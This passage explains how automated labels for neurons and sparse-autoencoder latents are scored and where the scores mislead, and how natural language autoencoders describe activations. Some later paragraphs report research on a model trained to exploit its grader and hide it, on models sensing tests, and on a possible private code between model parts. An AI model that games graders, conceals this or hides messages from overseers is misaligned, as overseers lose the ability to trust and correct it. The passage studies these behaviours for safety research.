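Most labels start from examples. An analyst runs many texts or images through the network, sorts them by how strongly they activate a unit or latent, and looks for something the top ten or twenty have in common. Hinton suggested an early version of this, which was to list the people for whom a unit is active. He had only 24 people to list, but nobody can look at every possible input to a language model. A list of the strongest cases also leaves out inputs that activate the feature weakly, and inputs that fit the label but don't activate the feature at all. For example, latent 6510 looked like a good detector of words that start with S, but Chanin and colleagues found that it doesn't activate on "short".

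A label therefore has to work as a prediction about inputs that the labeller hasn't seen, which means that one can score it.

### Overlap with labelled regions

For image networks, the scoring can use pictures in which people have already outlined and named the objects. Network Dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares those outlines with the regions where a unit is active. For unit k and concept c, the score is the *intersection over union*,

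IoU(k, c) = Σ |A_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |A_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|,

where A_k(x) is the set of pixels in image x at which the unit's activation exceeds a threshold, L_c(x) is the set of pixels that people have labelled c, and both sums run over all the images. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 1,200, and 600 pixels belong to both. The union is 1,600 pixels, so the score for "lamp" is 0.375. The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest score.

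This score drops when the unit is active outside the lamps or inactive on them. But the method can choose only from the concepts on its list, so a unit that responds equally to lamps and umbrellas gets labelled a lamp detector if nobody has outlined the umbrellas. Mu and Andreas (2020) used a similar comparison for text. According to *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), they recorded whether each neuron's activation was above or below a threshold and compared that pattern with the presence or absence of various concepts in the input.

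### Labels written by a language model

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, without using a fixed list of concepts. First, an explainer model receives some text with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short account of what the neuron responds to (summarised by Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, in *Automated Interpretability*). A simulator model is then given only this explanation and a text, and predicts the activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

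Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, even though the simulator misses the activation of 2. A high score mostly means that the explanation accounts for the strongest activations.

Simulation is expensive because the simulator has to produce so many numbers. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two cheaper tests that need only yes-or-no answers from a judge model:

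- In *detection*, the judge reads the label and several texts, and decides which texts activate the feature.
- In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each text are between markers, and the judge decides whether every marked token fits the label. If the label is "tight end" (a position in American football), a text with those words marked should pass, and a text about linemen with the word "about" marked should fail.

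Fuzzing can catch errors that detection misses. The label "articles about football" might pass a detection test for a latent that is active only on the words "tight end", but a reader can't tell from that label which words in an article should activate the latent.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes a version in which both tests give an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the judge rates a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The paper also argues that most of the variance in scores comes from choices in the labelling and scoring pipeline, so scores from different pipelines are hard to compare.

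OpenAI's announcement of the early work by Bills and colleagues, reproduced in AI Singapore's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024), acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored badly and that GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did. Only about 1,700 of some 300,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. By 2026, an average detection score of 0.90 for the latents of a sparse autoencoder was unremarkable. But much of that apparent progress comes from a change in what researchers measure. The earlier score is a correlation for neurons, many of which are polysemantic, while the detection score is the share of right answers for latents on a test where guessing gives 0.50.

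Labelling tens of thousands of latents is now routine. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a typical method, in which a language model is given ten random phrases that activate a latent and ten that don't, and writes a label for whatever distinguishes the first set. They used a dictionary of 65,536 latents for Llama 3.3 70B, of which 61,521 already had labels. Even so, when they compared the outputs of different chatbots, they wrote new labels for the 200 latents that differed most, to reduce the effect of bad labels.

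### Labels from outputs and directions

All these methods describe what activates a feature. People who want to steer a model with a feature need to know what it does to the output, which can be different. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that activates on apostrophes and mainly raises the score of a following "s". Neither fact can be derived from the other without running the model or reading its weights.

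*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes two methods that label features by their effect on the model's output. It tests how well descriptions capture what activates a feature and, separately, how the feature affects the output. Combining both methods with the usual description of top-activating examples gave the best results on both tests. The output-based descriptions were often more abstract than the input-based ones, and in some cases the two kinds together suggested a meaning that neither had alone.

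In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add a latent's direction to a language model's activations and train the model's later layers to write the label, without using the examples. They trained a model with 27 billion parameters on 48,000 existing labels that a judge model had rated as coherent and specific. The labels it wrote for new latents agreed with those latents' existing labels in 52 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the test set. For a model with one billion parameters, agreement was only 6 to 10 per cent when the latents came from one of its late layers.

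Once trained, this method is much faster than searching a corpus for examples, but it inherits the weaknesses of the labels it learns from. Meng and colleagues point out that those labels were guesses based on activating examples, so agreement with them does not prove that a new label is correct.

### A useful-looking score of 0.89

Consider a latent that is active on 10 of 100 snippets of text. Its label leads the judge to flag 20 snippets, of which 9 are right:

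| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the snippet | 9 | 11 |
| Judge does not flag it | 1 | 79 |

*Recall*, the share of activating snippets that the judge finds, is 9/10 = 0.90. *Precision*, the share of flagged snippets that activate the latent, is 9/20 = 0.45. More than half of the flagged snippets don't activate the latent, so the label is probably too broad, like "sport" for a latent that responds to tennis.

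Many tests use equal numbers of activating and non-activating snippets. The judge is right about 90 per cent of the activating snippets and 88 per cent (79 of 90) of the non-activating ones, so its expected accuracy on a balanced test is 0.89. The AUC for these yes-or-no answers is also 0.89. Both figures give the 10 activating snippets as much weight as the 90 non-activating ones, so they don't show how often the judge would raise a false alarm when using the label on ordinary text.

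The gap between balanced accuracy and precision grows for rarer latents. If the judge had the same error rates on a latent that is active on one snippet in 1,000, balanced accuracy would still be 0.89, but precision would be 0.007, meaning that the latent would be inactive on more than 99 per cent of the snippets the judge picked out. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, credits Ma and colleagues (2025) with a formal account of this bias towards recall.

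*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found that simulation had the same weakness. The score came from ten texts, five containing the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score reveals the mistake only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If "2001" appears in one text in 1,000, the chance of that is about 0.5 per cent, so an explanation that is wrong about half of what it covers would nearly always get a perfect score.

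"Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons" reports new tests of 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that matched it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, to look for responses that the explanation missed. The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

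Within this group, the original scores did not predict the new ones (the correlation was −0.1). This counts less against the original scores than it might seem to, because all 300 were between 0.8 and 1 and had little room to vary. But these were the top-scoring 0.6 per cent of explanations, and many were still worded too vaguely to test properly. Over 30 per cent of all the explanations contained "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks, and whether food "related to" pizza means its ingredients or Italian food in general.

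### One neuron, three labels

Even a label that works on fresh examples may work only on examples from the same source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model. For each neuron in the last layer, they looked at the ten sentences that activated it most strongly within a collection.

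The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and reported historical events, and those from novels described people taking out small objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone with only one of these collections would have given the neuron a clear label that seemed well supported.

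To check how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how they had been chosen. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the code space, or ten random sentences. The table shows how often both annotators found a pattern:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% |
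| Random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The annotators therefore did not just imagine the patterns. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is no evidence that the network uses that direction. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the layout of the code space. Each collection occupies its own region, and sentences with similar meanings are close together within it. The sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore often neighbours with something in common. In another collection, a different group of neighbours lies furthest out in the same direction.

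Some directions carried the same information in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often common tokens occurred at increasing levels of each neuron's activation. In any one collection, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation for 23 to 30 per cent of token-neuron pairs. Fewer than 2 per cent of pairs showed this pattern in all four, and many of those involved very common words such as "can" and "is".

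They studied neurons in a code for whole sentences, but sparse latents can also change their behaviour with the text, as Dorrell's latent for French loan words did. A test on held-out text from one collection can't detect such a change.

### From activation to effect

A label can also predict a feature's activations correctly without helping to predict what happens when someone changes those activations. Huang and colleagues tested this with tasks such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They ran the model on the same sentence with "2000" in place of "2023", copied the activations of the neurons labelled as tracking years, and inserted them into the original run. If the model uses those neurons to get the year, it should now output "2001".

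They ran such swaps on numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, choosing neurons in three ways: by how well GPT-4's explanations scored, by how closely the activations followed the relevant words, and at random. On most tasks, neurons chosen by explanation score had about as much effect as random ones. The number tasks were the exception, but even there the neurons that followed the words had a much larger effect. They found no single neuron that could change the answer on its own in any task.

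Using neurons as units is part of the problem. If hundreds of neurons together represent the year, replacing a few may have no effect even when their labels are right. But the neurons in the same layers whose activations followed the words had large effects as a group, so GPT-4's labels were also a poor way to find the neurons that mattered.

Sparse autoencoders give people better units, but knowing when a unit activates still doesn't establish what effect it has. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that, in general, no amount of data on how activations go together with a model's behaviour can determine what an intervention will do. Suppose a layer has two units, and h₂ is 0 on every prompt anyone has tried. A model that outputs h₁ and one that outputs h₁ + 5h₂ behave identically on those prompts. Adding 1 to h₂ leaves the first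 model's output unchanged but raises the second's by 5.

With access to the weights, one can do better by computing the gradient ∇F, which gives the change in the output F for a small change in each activation. The predicted effect of an edit Δ is then

Δ · ∇F,

averaged over the prompts. For removing a latent with value z and direction d, the edit is −zd.

Guo and colleagues compared the gradient's predictions with those of a linear probe fitted to the activations and outputs, using four pairs of language models and sparse autoencoders. Among latents whose removal had some effect, the gradient predicted the direction of change correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe could do worse than chance partly because it used only the last position in the text, so it predicted no change for a latent that was active only earlier.

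In an example picked afterwards to illustrate the point, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a standard importance test ranked first made almost no difference, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. Someone who read only the activations would have picked the wrong latent and might also have expected its removal to make "Turkish" less likely.

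### Good scores from random networks

If labels describe what a network has learned, a network that has learned nothing should be hard to label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with untrained versions that used the model's starting weights, random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, or random weights combined with the trained word embeddings. They trained sparse autoencoders on all of them, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 latents from each, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

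The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but the trained network scored more clearly above the random one in the smaller models. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word never had the same vector twice. The scores then fell almost to chance.

The control suggests an explanation. Even in a network with random weights, each word always enters as the same vector, and traces of that vector survive in the later layers. A latent can respond to those traces, so a label such as "the word 'because'" will be accurate and score well. A good score therefore shows that the label fits the latent, but not that the latent is a result of training.

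Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained networks from random ones. For each latent, they added up its activation on each distinct token in its top examples and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution. A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has 3 bits. Entropy stayed low in the random networks but rose from layer to layer in the trained ones, as one would expect if later features depend more on context and less on the particular word. But high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, since the control with random noise had the highest entropy throughout.

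Stability across training runs also separates trained networks from random ones, as the earlier result from Gerasimov and colleagues showed, but it does not measure what a latent means.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made part of the dictionary random instead of the network. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B in the usual way, and others under one of three restrictions:

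- *Frozen decoder*: the latents' directions are random and never change.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- *Frozen encoder*: the weights that determine which inputs activate a latent are random, and training adjusts only the threshold and the directions.

GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 latents of each type, and the labels were scored on 50 activating and 50 random non-activating texts. The average score was 0.90 for ordinary latents and 0.88 for soft-frozen ones. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

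The score of 0.88 came from a soft-frozen dictionary, which is far from random. Let w be a latent's starting direction and f a feature of the network at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction 0.8w + 0.6f satisfies the restriction and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. That is a strong resemblance in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. The encoder was also free to learn. The much weaker result for the frozen encoder suggests that learning which inputs should activate a latent matters for the score. Still, if a score barely changes when the directions can hardly move, it is weak evidence that those directions are the network's own.

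Good reconstruction doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features either. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Four types of sparse autoencoder each reconstructed 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

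### 101 latents called "plural nouns"

The scores so far test one feature at a time, so they can't show whether a label would fit another feature just as well. McCann examined this in a public collection of 722 hand-labelled latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82 per cent of them shared a label with at least one other latent. "Plural nouns" was the label for 101 latents, and "plural animate nouns" for another 36.

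McCann calls this *descriptive collision* and measures it in bits. Picking out one of N latents takes log₂ N bits of information. If a label belongs to n latents, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one. On average, labels therefore provide

log₂ N − Σ (n/N) log₂ n

bits, where the sum runs over the different labels. For 722 latents, the first term is 9.50. The second is 2.85, of which "plural nouns" alone contributes (101/722) × log₂ 101 = 0.93. The labels thus resolve 6.65 of the 9.50 bits, or 70 per cent. The remaining uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among about seven latents.

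The collection probably exaggerates the problem. Its most common labels concern singular and plural nouns, subjects and verbs, so the people who compiled it seem to have been looking for latents involved in grammatical agreement. The 101 latents also come from many layers and several kinds of component, so adding the layer to a label, as in "plural nouns, layer 5", would narrow the search. Some of the annotators' notes also narrowed it with details that short labels omit, such as that a latent was active in algebra or in several languages.

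Collision matters most when someone uses a label to make a claim about how the model works. The feature in "The model uses a plural-noun feature to choose the verb" could be any of 101 latents, and a detection score of 0.95 for one of them wouldn't show that the label fits that latent better than it fits the other 100.

McCann proposes a *discrimination score* as a remedy. It compares a latent f with the k other latents whose activity overlaps with it most. For each neighbour g, the test uses pairs of texts, one that activates f but not g and one that activates g but not f. The judge sees f's label and rates how likely each text is to activate f. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher rating to the text that activates f, averaged over the neighbours.

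If f is active on plural nouns in algebra and g on plural nouns in cookery, the label "plural nouns" fits both texts equally well, so it scores about 0.5. "Plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test takes about 32 times as much compute as a single detection score.

McCann published the definition without running a judge model, so the study doesn't show how machine-written labels would score. McCann expects them to collide even more than the hand-written ones, but did not measure this. The score also can't be used to test a pair of latents that form a hierarchy, because if g is active whenever f is, no text activates f without g.

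Another correction in the same paper takes less compute. It divides a label's detection score by the number of latents with that label, so a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009. But it counts only identical strings, so rewording one latent's label to "nouns in the plural" would restore the full score without adding any information about the latent.

### Harder tests

The simplest response to these results is to use harder negative examples, since random text is easy to reject. For a latent labelled "plural nouns", better negatives would be singular nouns and plural verbs, and for the neuron that responds to "2000", they would include "2001". In the example with 100 snippets, suppose a balanced test drew half of its negatives from the kind the judge wrongly flags and half from the kind it rejects. The judge's accuracy would drop from 0.89 to 0.70 without any change to the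 label.

Lamsiyah and colleagues count a few chosen examples as weak evidence for a label, and correct predictions on unseen positive and negative texts as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, they ask for hard negatives, counterexamples and a demonstration that the label separates the feature from similar ones. By that standard, most published scores are moderate evidence at best.

Counterexamples can also improve the label. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 generate inputs that might contradict its explanation, recorded the neuron's activations on them, and used the results to revise the explanation, which raised the scores. The final test then needs new examples, because a label will naturally do well on the examples it was revised to fit.

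Neither remedy shows what the feature does in the network. Showing that takes an intervention whose result the label predicts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a clear case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". When they replaced its "Texas" features with "California" ones, the answer became "Sacramento". The labels predicted that specific word, whereas simply damaging the representation of Texas would more likely have produced a vague or wrong answer. The "California" features might instead promote "Sacramento" whatever the question. Asking about the state's largest city would test this, because the same swap should then produce "Los Angeles" if the labels are right.

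A successful edit is not always evidence for the features used to make it. Korznikov and colleagues ran a benchmark in which an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74, those with frozen decoders 0.57 to 0.62, and those with soft-frozen decoders up to 0.78. The benchmark trains a mask to choose which latents to change, and with tens of thousands of directions available, even random ones can be combined into a useful edit. The Texas swap is a stricter test of labels because it uses them to choose which features to replace.

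The edit itself can also mislead. Replacing a layer's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction changes everything that the reconstruction gets wrong, in addition to the chosen latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference,

h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where z and z′ are the codes before and after the edit and D is the dictionary. They also recommend comparing the result with edits of the same size in other directions and checking answers that should stay the same.

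Even then, the edit may change the answer through a mechanism that the unedited model never uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which the edited direction had two parts. One varied with the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Moving activations along the combined direction carried information from the first part to the second, so the answer changed as the label predicted.

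## Can a network's internal states be put into sentences?

Each label in the last section described a single unit or latent. An activation in a language model combines many features, so anyone who wants to know what the model represents at some point in a text has to infer this from a list of labels, some of them wrong. Another approach is to train a second language model to describe the whole activation in sentences.

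*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained models to answer questions about activations. The training conversations began with a known instruction, such as to bring up quantum mechanics, so that the correct answers were known. Karvonen and colleagues later named such models *activation oracles*. Training them requires questions that researchers can already answer, and the question itself can prompt a plausible guess. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. When asked about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up a reason to do with a memorable brand name.

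### A round trip through English

The main subject of their paper is a method that needs no questions, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). Like any autoencoder, an NLA has to rebuild its own input, but its code is a piece of English text. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The *verbalizer* receives an activation h from one layer, in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs.
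- The *reconstructor* reads only z and estimates h. It keeps the layers up to the one that h came from and adds a learned map from its own activation to the estimate.

Training reduces the average squared error

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained*,

1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the score is 0.7.

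The reconstructor and the verbalizer learn from the same error in different ways. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the text as input and h as the target. The verbalizer can't learn this way because its output is a series of separate words, and a word can't change by a small amount, so it learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each gets a reward equal to minus its squared error. Training then makes descriptions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If four descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the first becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the other two don't affect the update.

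### Keeping the text readable

The training objective L does not require the text to make sense. The two parts could develop a private code in which "ibid" stands for one direction and "35" for another. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the variance explained kept rising. Training was also unstable when the parts started as plain copies of the model, because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense.

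Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both parts on example descriptions before starting reinforcement learning. To produce the examples, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described the information in each one that a language model would need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to estimate the activations from the descriptions. This brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

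A penalty on drift keeps the second stage from undoing the first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the penalty as growing when the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from their values after the warm start. A private code would therefore have to improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh the drift penalty.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. The writing did get steadily worse during training.

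### A rhyme and a reply in Russian

Claude Opus 4.6 completes the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a second line that ends in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggests that the model had chosen its rhyme before starting the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by editing the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and took the difference Δ. They then added it to the model's own activation at the line break:

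h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd or incoherent.

Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the edit may simply have made that word more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description and applied the difference in the same way. The new word doesn't name any number, but the model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random edit. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through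 the public version of the model.

The second case involved a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was changed to "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions referred to the language of the reply long before the reply began, and hardly ever to any other foreign language.

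This made them suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. That is better evidence than a good reconstruction score, because the descriptions led to a fact outside the network that people could check. The finding supports the general idea that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, but it doesn't confirm every sentence in the descriptions.

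They also had an automated auditor investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that grades its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The auditor could find the cause without seeing the training data when it used an NLA, but could not do so reliably with sparse autoencoders. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the same Haiku model, so its weights also held what that model had learned about those flaws. Some of what it wrote may have come from those weights instead of from the activation. This makes it harder to know what one activation contains, though it hardly matters to an auditor looking for leads.

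### True themes and false details

NLA descriptions contain many false claims. Given a text on Korean history, for example, an NLA named a historical source that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into claims and had another model check each one against the text. The model rated 64 per cent of claims about themes as supported, compared with 28 per cent of claims about people or other entities and 24 per cent of claims about details such as quotations. The researchers therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

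The share of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly constant with further training, even though removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details even increased under the standard training method, while the descriptions became more useful for predicting what the model would do.

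Lek and colleagues point out that the reward can be the same for descriptions of different situations. Suppose one description fits activations that are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and another fits activations that are 0 three times out of four and otherwise −2 or 2. For both, the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so they earn the same reward. A training signal that distinguishes such cases limited the growth of unsupported details in three families of models, without making the descriptions less useful.

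Rewarding accuracy directly can make descriptions vague. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B with an extra reward, using Claude to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims mainly because they became vaguer. Applying it only for the last 50 steps, after 500 ordinary ones, made the claims more accurate with much less loss of detail.

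Their tests also show that descriptions with errors can still be useful. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The activations therefore held information missing from the model's direct answers. But with more training, the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how the model might have solved a mathematics problem, even as the reconstruction kept improving.

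### Nearly the same score from false descriptions

Independent researchers tested how much the finished descriptions depend on Claude's guesses in the warm start, using the released training code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one run they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. Praise for Carthage in the form of metaphors lasted a little longer, but after 200 steps only 0.6 per cent of the descriptions still mentioned the city. Words that don't help the reconstruction take up space, so training tends to remove them.

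In another run, they had Claude write deliberately implausible descriptions for the warm start. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged the claims that each NLA made about 1,000 new texts:

| Warm start | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Implausible descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

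The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Training also made the normal NLA's claims less plausible.

The reconstructor may have needed only a little true information. Even when Claude made up the rest of a description, it nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly. Another NLA reached 0.67 after a warm start that used only the final paragraph of each normal description, which is about the last token. The false claims could also have carried information. If Claude tended to invent one kind of story for recipes and another for court rulings, the reconstructor could learn to tell the two apart even if both stories were false.

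The test covered one small model, used 20,000 documents instead of the original 100,000, and relied on another model to judge plausibility. Even the normal NLA did much worse than the one for Opus 4.6, so the results may not carry over to larger models. But the Opus NLA explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either NLA in the test, so explaining more of the variance doesn't mean that more of the claims are true.

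### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that we should expect false claims, because a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. Their example is a description with two claims: that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough for the reconstructor to locate the activation, deleting the second doesn't change the score. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, lowers the score only if the new words move the reconstruction further from h.

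*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a score based on reconstructing activations from their descriptions. The score matched a description with the right one of 40 activations 95 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. But changing a single token to make a claim false moved the reconstruction by only 1.6°, when it was already 22° away from the true activation. The change was almost perpendicular to the existing error. If it were exactly perpendicular, the new error would be about √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06°, which agrees with the measured increase of 0.06°. Using the description of a different activation increased the error by 23.86°. Reconstruction error can therefore easily be used to identify which activation a text describes, but it barely changes when one claim in the text is false.

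A perfect reconstruction would, in one sense, capture what a state does, because the later layers would receive the same numbers and produce the same output. But a person reading the description doesn't have those layers and has to rely on what the sentence means.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that their objective doesn't require the text to relate to the activation's content, and that their accuracy figures cover claims about the text, not about the model's reasoning. They treat descriptions as hypotheses and support each case study with another method, such as steering or a search of the training data. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge these checks but worry that there may be nothing to check the descriptions against when people use NLAs to find hidden goals and deception, which is what people most want to use them for.

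The clearest disagreement is about whether a model believes it is being tested. On many tests, the NLA's descriptions of Opus 4.6 suggested that it did, though the model never wrote this. Such descriptions were more common on tests than in real use, and tended to be rarer when the prompts were more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would vary in the same way. A third check fits their alternative less well. The NLA researchers steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt that mentioned a test and on a matched prompt that didn't, and the descriptions changed as expected. However, a model could represent the idea of a test without believing that it is being tested.

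A correct account of why a model did something should also help predict what it would do if the prompt were different. According to Bazzani and Mossing, Karvonen and colleagues found that NLA descriptions were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

Šekrst and Geld suggest a test for individual claims that builds on the rhyme experiment. A researcher edits only the part of a description that explains what the state does. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score gives that part no support. If it changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes having the verbalizer describe how an activation changes between two layers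 instead. That is closer to describing a computation, but the same objection would apply, because a text could identify the change without explaining it.

### Directions tied to words

NLAs produce a description for every activation, whether or not its content can be put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look instead for the part of an activation that the model itself is in a position to express. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change to the activation at one position would affect the last layer's activations at that position and all later ones. It averages this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts:

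J = E[∂h_final / ∂h].

Multiplying J by the token-score matrix U gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation that lies far along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to write "spider" at some point, though not necessarily next. Because J is an average over contexts, if a direction raises the score of "spider" in some contexts and lowers it equally in others, the effects cancel out. J also includes the average effect of later layers, which the token lists for MLP neurons left out because they used U alone.

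There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions together could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore combine only a few at a time, with positive weights. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions were typically active at once. They never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions would.

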